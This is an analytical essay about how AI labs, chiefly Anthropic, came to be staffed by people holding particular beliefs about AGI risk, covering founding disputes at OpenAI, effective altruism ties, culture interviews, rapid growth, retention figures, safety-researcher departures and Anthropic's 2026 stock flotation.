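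Other quarrels were about power and credit. Amodei was angry when Brockman and Altman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him, and he fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. In 2019 he asked for a promotion, and Altman told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman.

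Neither condition was directly about safety, though reporting to the board would have given Amodei more freedom to act on it. The founders probably wanted a different kind of lab because they were concerned about safety, and gave up on getting it inside OpenAI because of the quarrels. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo dividing AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

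Leaders on both sides of the split believed in scaling, so that belief did little to determine who left OpenAI for Anthropic. The choice depended more on how much people feared what scaling would produce, whom they trusted with it, and whether they got on with Amodei, whose circle at OpenAI was nicknamed "the pandas". Achiam, who had stood up to Musk over safety, did not leave with them.

### The case for a lab at the frontier

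Anthropic said rather little about its beliefs for two years, then published them at length in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The document opens by explaining that the company was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and might not go well.

The first step in the argument is that scaling will probably continue, based on the scaling laws that several founders helped measure at OpenAI. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. The company expected roughly another thousandfold increase over the next five years. Many of its staff felt that a jump of that size could produce human-level performance on most tasks.

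Anthropic called this an informed intuition, and the projected increase in computation is less dramatic than it looks. Scaling laws relate performance to how many times computation is multiplied by a given factor. A thousandfold increase is three multiplications by ten and a 250-fold increase is about 2.4, so the coming jump would be about a quarter larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That earlier jump was very impressive, but the conclusion depends on how far one thinks GPT-3 was from human ability, which the scaling law does not measure. Anthropic acknowledged that most of its internal disagreement was about that distance.

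Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" concluded that there was a "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within ten years. Anthropic meant this figure, which is well below Legg's even odds by 2028, as a minimum that an outsider should accept from public facts. Its staff tended to think the whole picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong.

The second step is that the danger is serious. A chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people may have the same difficulty with a system more capable than they are. If its goals conflict with theirs, they may not notice in time. Rapid progress could also set off races in which companies or governments deploy systems they have no good reason to trust.

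Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the problem would be. It described three kinds of world:

- In an optimistic one, existing methods are already largely enough to keep advanced AI under control.
- In an intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- In a pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

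Anthropic said it should act as if the pessimistic case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. If it found the case was true, its job would be to "sound the alarm". This is an unusual plan for a company, since success would mean giving up its main product.

Other people worried about AI most often reject the third step, from believing AI is dangerous to building it. Anthropic argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, including its own Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from the models themselves. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because interpretability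 research and several kinds of training require control of the model's internals.

OpenAI had reached nearly the same conclusion in its 2018 charter, reasoning that a lab must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI arrives. Anthropic's argument gives more reasons and supports a more modest policy, since safety researchers need a model close to the best available but not one that surpasses it. Anthropic more or less followed this policy in 2022. It trained the first version of its model Claude that spring, used it for safety research, and withheld it from the public until the gap with other companies' models had narrowed. Amodei said at CFR that the delay lasted roughly six months, came just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and probably had real commercial consequences.

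The case for such a lab is weakest on what happens to it over time, because it has to raise money to stay near the frontier and investors want a return. In *Anthropic*, a published note on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it didn't really discuss incentives. He argued that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He also asked whether other labs would take any notice of the safety research that Anthropic published. Anthropic acknowledged that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" when discussing its belief in rapid progress. It made no similar admission about its belief that Anthropic should exist, where a founder's interest is much more obvious.

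Anthropic itself gave the exposure explanation for how its staff came to agree. It wrote that in 2019 it had seemed possible that progress would run into "walls", such as logical reasoning, long-term memory or multimodality (the handling of images and sound as well as text). Several walls had since fallen, and so "most of us have become increasingly convinced" that progress would continue.

Anthropic's claim in the essay that its staff had grown more convinced is weaker than it sounds. The people it describes had thought rapid progress quite likely since 2019, so the evidence made believers more confident and converted few sceptics, if any. "Most of us" also meant different people in 2023 than in 2021, and a company can truthfully report growing conviction when nobody has changed their mind, if newcomers are more convinced than existing staff. Anthropic wrote in the same essay that its concerns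 about safety influenced its hiring.

### Amodei's 2022 memo

The public essay set out its three kinds of world without saying how likely each was. In an internal memo the year before, Amodei had put the chance that AGI would lead to the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30%, and added that truly capable AI seemed "more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons". The Washington Post found the memo in court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Post's report.

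Amodei was not writing the memo for customers or the press, so it is good evidence that he was not exaggerating the danger to make his company's products seem powerful, as critics often suspect AI executives of doing. The memo was also a way of spreading his belief among employees. Those who had been vaguely worried now had a number from the chief executive, and a reason to think they would have to defend a much lower one.

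Amodei's estimate seems to have been stable. At an event in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). This is the middle of his 2022 range, although the models had improved enormously in the three years between. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or his estimate may never have depended much on how any particular model behaved. The two figures cover slightly different outcomes, though, since a future can go really badly without destroying or permanently stunting humanity.

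A person who believes this figure needs a very good reason to build AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% with Anthropic in the race and would be 26% without it. With eight billion people alive, Anthropic's presence would save 80 million lives on average, which would justify a great deal of effort. But if its presence makes competitors hurry, the chance without it might instead be 24%, and the company would be doing harm on the same scale. The founders' decision depended on whether Anthropic would slightly lower the risk or slightly raise it. Nobody could measure that, so their confidence must have come largely from their confidence in themselves.

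The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that they saw secrecy as part of being careful. The Information reports that Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* has become essential reading for Anthropic's employees, and that Amodei identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Amodei had taken a similar view of secrecy before he joined OpenAI. In early 2016, he and Karnofsky argued with Brockman at their shared house about whom to tell if AI was going to change everyone's life. Brockman thought its makers should inform all 300 million Americans. Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first about something as sensitive as the speed of progress. According to To Vima, Brockman later saw this as a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

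### The ties to effective altruism

Dario Amodei was an effective altruist, or something very close to one, before he worked on AI. His sister, Daniela Amodei, said on a podcast that in about 2007 or 2008 he was a fan of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded to find unusually effective charities. Dario did not join Baidu until 2014. He was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early Anthropic employee, was the 67th.

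These details come from *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), an anonymous post on the main effective altruism forum. They suggest that Amodei wanted to do as much good as possible several years before he saw a speech-recognition model improve with size. They do not show that the movement taught him to fear AI, since most of its members were thinking about global poverty in those years.

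Amodei had a closer tie to effective altruism through the house he shared with Karnofsky and Christiano, but spending time among effective altruists did not determine anyone's opinions. Brockman visited often and became interested in some of the movement's ideas through Karnofsky, yet he stayed at OpenAI when Amodei left to found Anthropic.

Three of the movement's largest donors invested early in Anthropic: Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of Open Philanthropy's work; Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in 2022. Investors can want a profit as well as a safer world, so these investments are weak evidence of the founders' opinions. They do show who found the founders credible before Anthropic had a product. As with Thiel and DeepMind, the people most willing to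 fund the project already took its premise seriously.

Anthropic also gave people from the movement some formal power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders, appoints some of the company's directors. In March 2025 burner2 listed three trustees: Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Shah and Bahl worked mainly on global health and poverty, so their appointments suggest that the founders trusted the movement's general way of making decisions, beyond its views on AI. However, the list dates from four years after the founding, so it is weak evidence of who worked there in 2021.

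The post also notes that Anthropic employs a researcher on the welfare of AI models and has a company value about maximising good outcomes for humanity in the long run. Both resemble the movement's ideas, but people outside it could have arrived at them too. The founders' reported pledge to give away 80% of their shares is stronger evidence, because it is expensive and few people outside the movement give away most of their wealth.

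### "A bit of an outdated term"

When a Wired reporter asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said that she was not the expert on it, did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

burner2 did not object to their keeping the label at a distance, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak, and expected to trust Anthropic less on more important matters. Others in the discussion were harsher. One pointed out that Daniela Amodei was married to a founder of two of the movement's best-known institutions, and quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Some readers thought that citing a wedding page was a low blow. Another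 commenter had a more practical complaint: if companies take money and staff from a community and never say so, people will underrate the community and stop supporting it.

An Anthropic employee replied that he would not have made the quoted statements and thought they were misleading on their own. He identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. He described the company as far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than an organisation that was part of it. He also asked for some charity towards people when a journalist was searching their past remarks for contradictions.

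His description is probably the most accurate one in the exchange. Daniela Amodei may well have stopped thinking of herself as an effective altruist, but "outdated" is hard to defend when the head of the movement's central organisation was one of the trustees. Caution was understandable, because Bankman-Fried's fraud had damaged the movement's reputation and many people in the AI industry believed, rightly or wrongly, that effective altruists had been behind Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in 2023.

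The denials make selection harder to measure. If employees learn that the label is embarrassing, fewer will call themselves effective altruists in a survey, even if their beliefs haven't changed. Asking what they think AGI will do, and when they started to think so, would be much more useful.

By 2025 the effective altruism movement also had a financial interest in Anthropic. One commenter guessed that shareholders sympathetic to the movement held $5 billion to $30 billion or more of the company's stock. Another observed that charities hoping for some of that money might hesitate to criticise the company. Financial incentives could therefore influence people who have never worked at a lab, including some who advise students on whether to join one. However, much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

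### Screening the first employees

Legg had sounded out DeepMind's applicants in conversation, and Anthropic made a similar conversation a stage of its hiring. The Post reported that recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for policy and back-office jobs. It cited former employees, who spoke anonymously, and a copy of Anthropic's careers page that the Internet Archive saved in May 2022. Even without the employees' accounts, the saved page shows that the interview existed when Anthropic was about a year old and had no public product.

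A company might reasonably ask a safety researcher about AI risk because the answer bears on the work, but it has less need to ask back-office staff such as accountants. If Anthropic screened accountants for their attitude to the mission, it wanted agreement for its own sake, or at least wanted to avoid employing people who thought the mission silly. Accountants also don't train models, so those at Anthropic in 2022 had either arrived with their beliefs about AGI or picked them up from colleagues and public events.

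An Anthropic hiring manager described the interview in a text to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to the report that Slashdot quotes. The remark sounds like a joke, and its date is unclear, so it may refer to a later version of the interview. It suggests that the people running the process knew how it looked from outside. It is not publicly known how many candidates failed the early interview, or for what answers.

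*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) gives a recruit's view of the company from October 2022 to May 2023. Vendrov wrote down very little at the time, reconstructed the dialogue from memory, and warns that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented because they are easier to remember. He was one junior employee, so his recollections cannot establish what was typical, but they include details that an official account would probably leave out.

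After his interviews, Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. An Anthropic co-founder took him aside to talk about how to make AI go well. When Vendrov said that the government would do nothing until it was far too late, the co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that "They trust me." Vendrov thinks he decided to join at that moment. The co-founder had persuaded him that these particular people were in a position to help, which is a large part of the fourth founding belief. Vendrov was already convinced that AI was dangerous, since both jobs he was choosing between were concerned with that danger.

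Then a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov could not quite tell whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes. (The fraction differs from the 80% in other accounts of the founders' pledge. Vendrov may have misremembered it, or the founders may have promised more than they asked of staff.)

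Like the pay cut that Brockman considered using as a test at OpenAI, the request puts off people who mainly want to get rich. It is a small sacrifice for someone who already planned to give the money away, so it favours effective altruists without anyone mentioning the movement. But it is a poor test of beliefs about AGI, because people can sign if they are generous but think AGI is a fantasy, or if they expect the shares to be worthless.

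The pledge also only partly weakens the incentive explanation. If an employee's shares are eventually worth $3 million, a two-thirds pledge leaves $1 million to keep and $2 million to give. But a committed donor may care just as much about the $2 million, because it could pay for malaria nets or safety researchers. That donor still has a strong reason to want the company to succeed, and the reason is harder to recognise as a bias because it is unselfish.

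Vendrov found about forty people working on two cramped floors in San Francisco. One day at lunch someone said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk" (existential risk). Vendrov's teammate disagreed, saying some of them were there because the technology was really cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

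So the filter was imperfect, since at least one of the forty had a different main reason for being there, though a person can both enjoy building AI and worry about it. The phrase "we're all here because" suggests that the first speaker had seldom heard anyone disagree, and the pause suggests that the teammate had broken a mild taboo. In a company of that size, where everyone might eat together, a newcomer would quickly learn which motives were respectable. When the office brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote to the staff the next day that it set the wrong tone, since they were not there to get rich, and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

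By November, Vendrov had doubts about the company's strategy. It was pursuing dull commercial uses, such as automated customer support, to earn revenue, raise money, train bigger models and do more research. He could not see how its work on making assistants helpful, honest and harmless would carry over to much more powerful systems. His colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism, so he told himself to be more open-minded. By December he felt the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments.

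Vendrov's case does not fit neatly into any of the three explanations. Selection had brought in someone who feared AI and hoped Anthropic could help, but his hope weakened after a few months there. The arguments he heard kept him working but apparently did not convince him. If someone had surveyed the forty employees that winter, he might well have given the expected answers, because he thought that the fault was probably his and that he needed to find better evidence. When he told his manager that he was not getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours and do them after the projects the company needed.

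## Growth, departures and a changing workforce, 2023 to 2026

When Vendrov joined Anthropic in October 2022, a newcomer could probably have spoken to everyone there within a week. By 30 September 2026 the company had about 5,300 employees, as Cameron reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). The founders of a forty-person company can judge every candidate themselves and notice disagreement in casual conversation, but with thousands of staff they must leave most of this to interviewers they may barely know.

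### How fast the labs grew

The available headcounts vary in quality. The DeepMind total is calculated from TIME's figures for the size of one group and its share of the staff. The first OpenAI figure comes from newspaper coverage of the staff revolt in November 2023. The other two come from *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), an essay the engineer Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving the company. The 2024 Anthropic numbers come from Amodei, as repeated by Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors.

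| Lab | Date | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2023, after its merger with Google Brain | about 2,400 |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | about 770 |
| OpenAI | mid-2024 | just over 1,000 |
| OpenAI | mid-2025 | over 3,000 |
| Anthropic | October 2022 | about 40 |
| Anthropic | around the start of 2024 | about 300 |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | about 950 |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | about 5,300 |

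The figure of 40 may be too low. Contrary Research also reports that Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, 471% more than in 2022, which implies about 190 in 2022. Vendrov may have counted only those he saw around the office.

In November 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic had slowed its hiring to maintain quality, because "talent density beats talent mass". He wanted senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast, criteria that test ability more than belief. The slowdown did not last. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). Even if all of them stayed, more than four in five of the people working there in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months.

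DeepMind has grown more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work. Since 2022, research and engineering staff had grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. A projection that applies the 27% rate to DeepMind's whole workforce from 2023 gives about 4,900 people in 2026.

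### DeepMind after Google Brain

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Google had hired Brain's researchers through its own process, which didn't include a conversation with Legg about how soon AGI might arrive. They knew large neural networks well, and some had helped invent the transformer, but Google hadn't chosen them for believing that such networks would lead to AGI.

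Legg's internal AGI group has about 600 members, a quarter of the merged lab. It has a messaging channel and holds meetings where members present ideas or listen to outside speakers. Legg described the members to TIME as "just a bunch of people at DeepMind who are passionate about AGI". Membership is a loose measure of belief, because sceptics might join out of curiosity and some believers might not bother to join.

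The merger makes the figure even harder to interpret. If half of the 2,400 staff came from Brain and hardly any of them joined the group, then about half of the old DeepMind staff did, which would suggest that DeepMind had attracted or produced many enthusiasts. If people from both teams were equally likely to join, then a quarter of each team did, and Legg's conversations with applicants had little visible effect. TIME did not report how many members came from Brain.

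Google also organised DeepMind more tightly around Gemini, its family of language models. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month delay for some strategically sensitive papers.

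Five current and former employees told Nolan that the recent departures were due to rival companies' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Fear of AGI was not among the reasons they gave. Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If they had mainly wanted a more cautious employer, Meta would probably not have hired nearly as many of them as Anthropic did.

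These departures may still have changed what the remaining staff believe. Hassabis wanted AGI mainly as a tool for science, and many of those who left had done the work that best fitted that aim. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues from the project followed him. Silver, who had worked on the Atari system, left after nearly 13 years to start his own company. People who care most about open-ended research have the strongest reason to leave a lab that is turning towards products, regardless of when they expect AGI.

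### The letter at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman returned within the week.

The signers complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". OpenAI's staff faced a real version of the choice that Anthropic later asked job applicants to imagine, and about 95% of them took the company's side. But the board had not told them of any particular danger that closing OpenAI would prevent. An employee who feared AGI could sign in good conscience, thinking that destroying the lab would only hand the work to people who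 cared less.

Employees also had money at stake. They were about to be able to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. The promise of jobs at Microsoft meant they risked little by threatening to resign. Once most of a team had signed, anyone who held out would have had to explain why to colleagues they might soon be working with again.

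These motives explain the near-unanimity better than shared beliefs about AGI do. In the staff vote that Hao described in 2020, employees disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, and OpenAI is unlikely to have reached 95% agreement on such questions while hiring hundreds more people. But almost everyone there had a job, colleagues and some financial interest in the company. Sutskever also signed the letter, although he had voted to dismiss Altman a few days earlier and his beliefs about AGI had presumably not changed since then.

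Loyalty to Altman is harder to separate from selection. The people who trusted him least had the strongest reason to leave with the Amodeis in 2020, and everyone who joined afterwards chose a company he ran. The 2023 workforce was therefore probably more loyal to him than the 2020 workforce, even if nobody had come to trust him more. So the letter may be good evidence of selection for trust in a leader, but not of selection for the founding beliefs.

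### Safety staff leave

The people most worried about AGI began leaving OpenAI soon afterwards. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team, resigned. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and disbanded it after they left. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Schulman, one of the founding researchers, left for Anthropic in August, and Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October.

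Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about thirty to about sixteen. The roughly fourteen who left were nearly half of that group but little more than 1% of a company of just over 1,000 people. Their departure could therefore affect which warnings reached OpenAI's leaders much more than it affected the average opinion among staff.

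OpenAI then hired about 2,000 people in a year. French-Owen found that after one year he had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues. In a company growing that fast, a recruit is likely to learn its purpose from someone who arrived a few months earlier. In August 2026 Brundage said that OpenAI had hired many people who did not know the mission. He is a critic of the company who had left almost two years before, and he gave no number. If he is right, though, OpenAI had stopped screening some of its recruits for even basic knowledge of the founding beliefs. Such recruits do not necessarily reject the mission and may never have thought about it.

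### What the retention figures measure

Anthropic seems to lose fewer people. Citing a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, Nolan's *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025) described Anthropic as taking top engineers from both rivals. When Meta offered researchers enormous sums in 2025, Amodei refused to match them because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. He said that people were staying anyway, which he attributed to the mission, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

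Zeki's newer figures date from August 2026, when the company used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these workers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

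A ratio of hires to departures depends on growth as well as loyalty. Two labs that each begin the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them have retained the same share of their staff. If one hires 200 people and the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22.

But growth does not explain the whole gap. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% in 2025, a ratio of 22 means that departures equalled about 7% of the January staff. For OpenAI, assuming growth of 97%, the figure is about 21%. These results are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Anthropic was better at keeping researchers.

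It is less clear that the mission kept them. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. A researcher who left during that period would have given up any unvested shares while they were multiplying in value. Both the selection and the incentive explanations predict high retention at such a company.

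### The share-price question

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cited a source who said Amodei was concerned that people were joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

A researcher can have both motives. Some told Axios that they wanted to earn what they could before AI automated much of their work and weakened their bargaining power. They want to be paid now because they take the prospect of very capable AI seriously.

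Three weeks later, Mills (2026) described in *Scoop* how Anthropic tries to tell the two motives apart. An employee nominated by colleagues conducts each culture interview. One applicant recalled the question about a safety decision that sends the stock to zero, while others remembered a milder one about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions differ because the company suggests them but does not fully script them. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced.

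Two former employees told Mills that this question was not originally part of the interview. Posts on Blind, a website where employees write anonymously about their companies, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. They would have learned less from it in 2022, when the shares might easily have ended up worthless and a candidate could accept losing them without feeling much. As the shares rose, interviewers could learn more from the answer about what a candidate cared about, but candidates also had a stronger reason to lie.

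Mills also cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, who runs a coaching company, said this is a sensible investment if it raises a salary by $200,000. Much of the coaching presumably covers technical questions, and it is unclear how many candidates rehearse the question about the shares. That question has been available in news coverage since August 2026, so candidates can prepare for it without paying a coach.

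Candidates can make such a test nearly useless by rehearsing their answers. Suppose 40 out of 100 candidates care mainly about the mission and 60 mainly about money. If 36 of the mission-driven candidates and 18 of the others pass, two-thirds of those who pass care mainly about the mission. If the others learn the expected answer and 48 of them pass, the proportion drops to 43%, barely above the 40% expected from choosing at random.

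Honesty can also count against a candidate. One person wrote on Blind that they had told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and would rather combine doing good with a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they added. A person who believes in the mission could reasonably give that answer, especially if they have financial commitments.

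The question may still be useful, since some people who mainly want money will read about it and apply elsewhere. But like the charity pledge the recruiter put to Vendrov, it is a poor test of beliefs about AGI even when everyone answers honestly.

### Karnofsky and Carlsmith join Anthropic

Rapid hiring also brought in people who clearly shared the founders' beliefs. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky joined in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. As a "member of technical staff", he reported to Kaplan and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. He had argued for years that AI might transform the world, but his case reveals little about Anthropic's hiring in general because he is married to the company's president.

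Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in October 2025 after nearly seven years and joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets it out. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explains his decision in detail and recalls a summary of the ideas his team was set up to investigate: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The phrase covers most of the founding beliefs but leaves out whether careful people should build AI, which he had to consider before taking the job.

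He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. But he guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, because he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He thought his own work there might be worth doing even if that guess was wrong. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also wanted to see how they worked.

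Carlsmith took the objections to joining Anthropic seriously. One was that the company already employed too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise it. He agreed that this was a real problem, but joined anyway. Another was that working there would change his opinions. He was glad he had already published his main views and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, but he did not want to rule out learning from his colleagues. He also recognised that a salary and shares might distort his judgement, and intended to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

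Few lab employees have recorded their beliefs before joining as clearly as Carlsmith did. If he becomes much less worried after a few years at Anthropic, others will be able to see the change and ask what caused it. Before joining, he also thought he was "substantially more worried" about AI that pursues goals of its own than was typical among Anthropic's leaders and staff.

### Coxon resigns

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

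Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity vested, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026). This makes it hard to attribute what he said to financial interest. Companies commonly make new employees wait a year for their first shares. If Anthropic did so, Coxon, one of the most frightened people on its staff, had worked there for only about ten months.

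Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger, but only Coxon concluded that he should leave.

Resignations like this one leave the remaining staff more united in the belief that careful people should build AGI. Self-selection among applicants has the same effect. Someone who becomes more afraid of AGI but still holds that belief can stay, as Hubinger did, and may feel more obliged to.

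### The flotation and the statement

Anthropic began selling its shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. At that price the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). Early employees with very large holdings raise the average. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 people, or about half the staff, held more than $10 million, so the typical stake was probably around that figure. Estimates of the number with more than $100 million range from at least 400, in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026), to about 600.

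Before the flotation, employees could sell shares only on occasions such as the sale that Anthropic arranged in February 2026, which Sacra puts at $5 billion to $6 billion. Now they can sell vested shares on the stock exchange once the restrictions end, and IANS reports that staff other than the founders could sell some on the first day. This means that a worried employee who had stayed for the money can afford to leave, as can a contented one who would like to retire or an effective altruist who would rather spend the money on safety research than keep working. What they share is having joined early enough to become rich, so Anthropic is likely to lose staff from the years when its hiring was most selective.

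The flotation should have the opposite effect on applicants. Employees hold 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91. Nobody who joins after the flotation will get such terms, so people looking for a sudden fortune have less reason to choose Anthropic than they had in 2025 and may prefer a younger company. But Anthropic can offer new recruits shares they can sell, which will attract people who want high pay without much risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so both kinds of applicant can at least learn about the founding beliefs before they join.

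The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its promises to pause development whether or not other companies did. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

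Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI in 2017 probably made it easier for effective altruists to accept jobs there. The statement could make jobs at Anthropic harder to accept. A student who is worried about AI, and whose friends or teachers have signed it, now has to give them a reason for applying. Some will decide not to apply. Those who still do will tend to trust Anthropic strongly, care less about the safety community's opinion, or believe, like Carlsmith, that they can do good at a company they partly distrust.

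Nobody can measure these effects yet, since the statement is less than three weeks old. If it deters worried applicants, it will make Anthropic's staff less worried on average, which the signers presumably did not want. They might answer that a company with fewer respected safety researchers would find it harder to reassure governments and the public.

### Did growth dilute the beliefs?

A growing lab can gain people who hold its founding beliefs while their share of the staff falls. If 900 of the 1,000 people at Anthropic at the end of 2024 had thought AGI could be catastrophic, and half of the next 4,300 had too, the number of worried employees would have risen from 900 to 3,050 while their share fell from 90% to 58%. Keeping the share at even 80% would have required nearly 78% of the newcomers to hold the belief, which is more than 3,300 people in 21 months.

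The AI safety community was far too small to supply thousands of recruits, so it is hard to see where they would all have come from. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Former employees may have left because they disliked the changes, so they are more likely than most to describe a decline. Carlsmith's impression that he was more worried than his new colleagues is also consistent with a diluted culture, but he would probably have been more worried than the typical employee in 2022 too.

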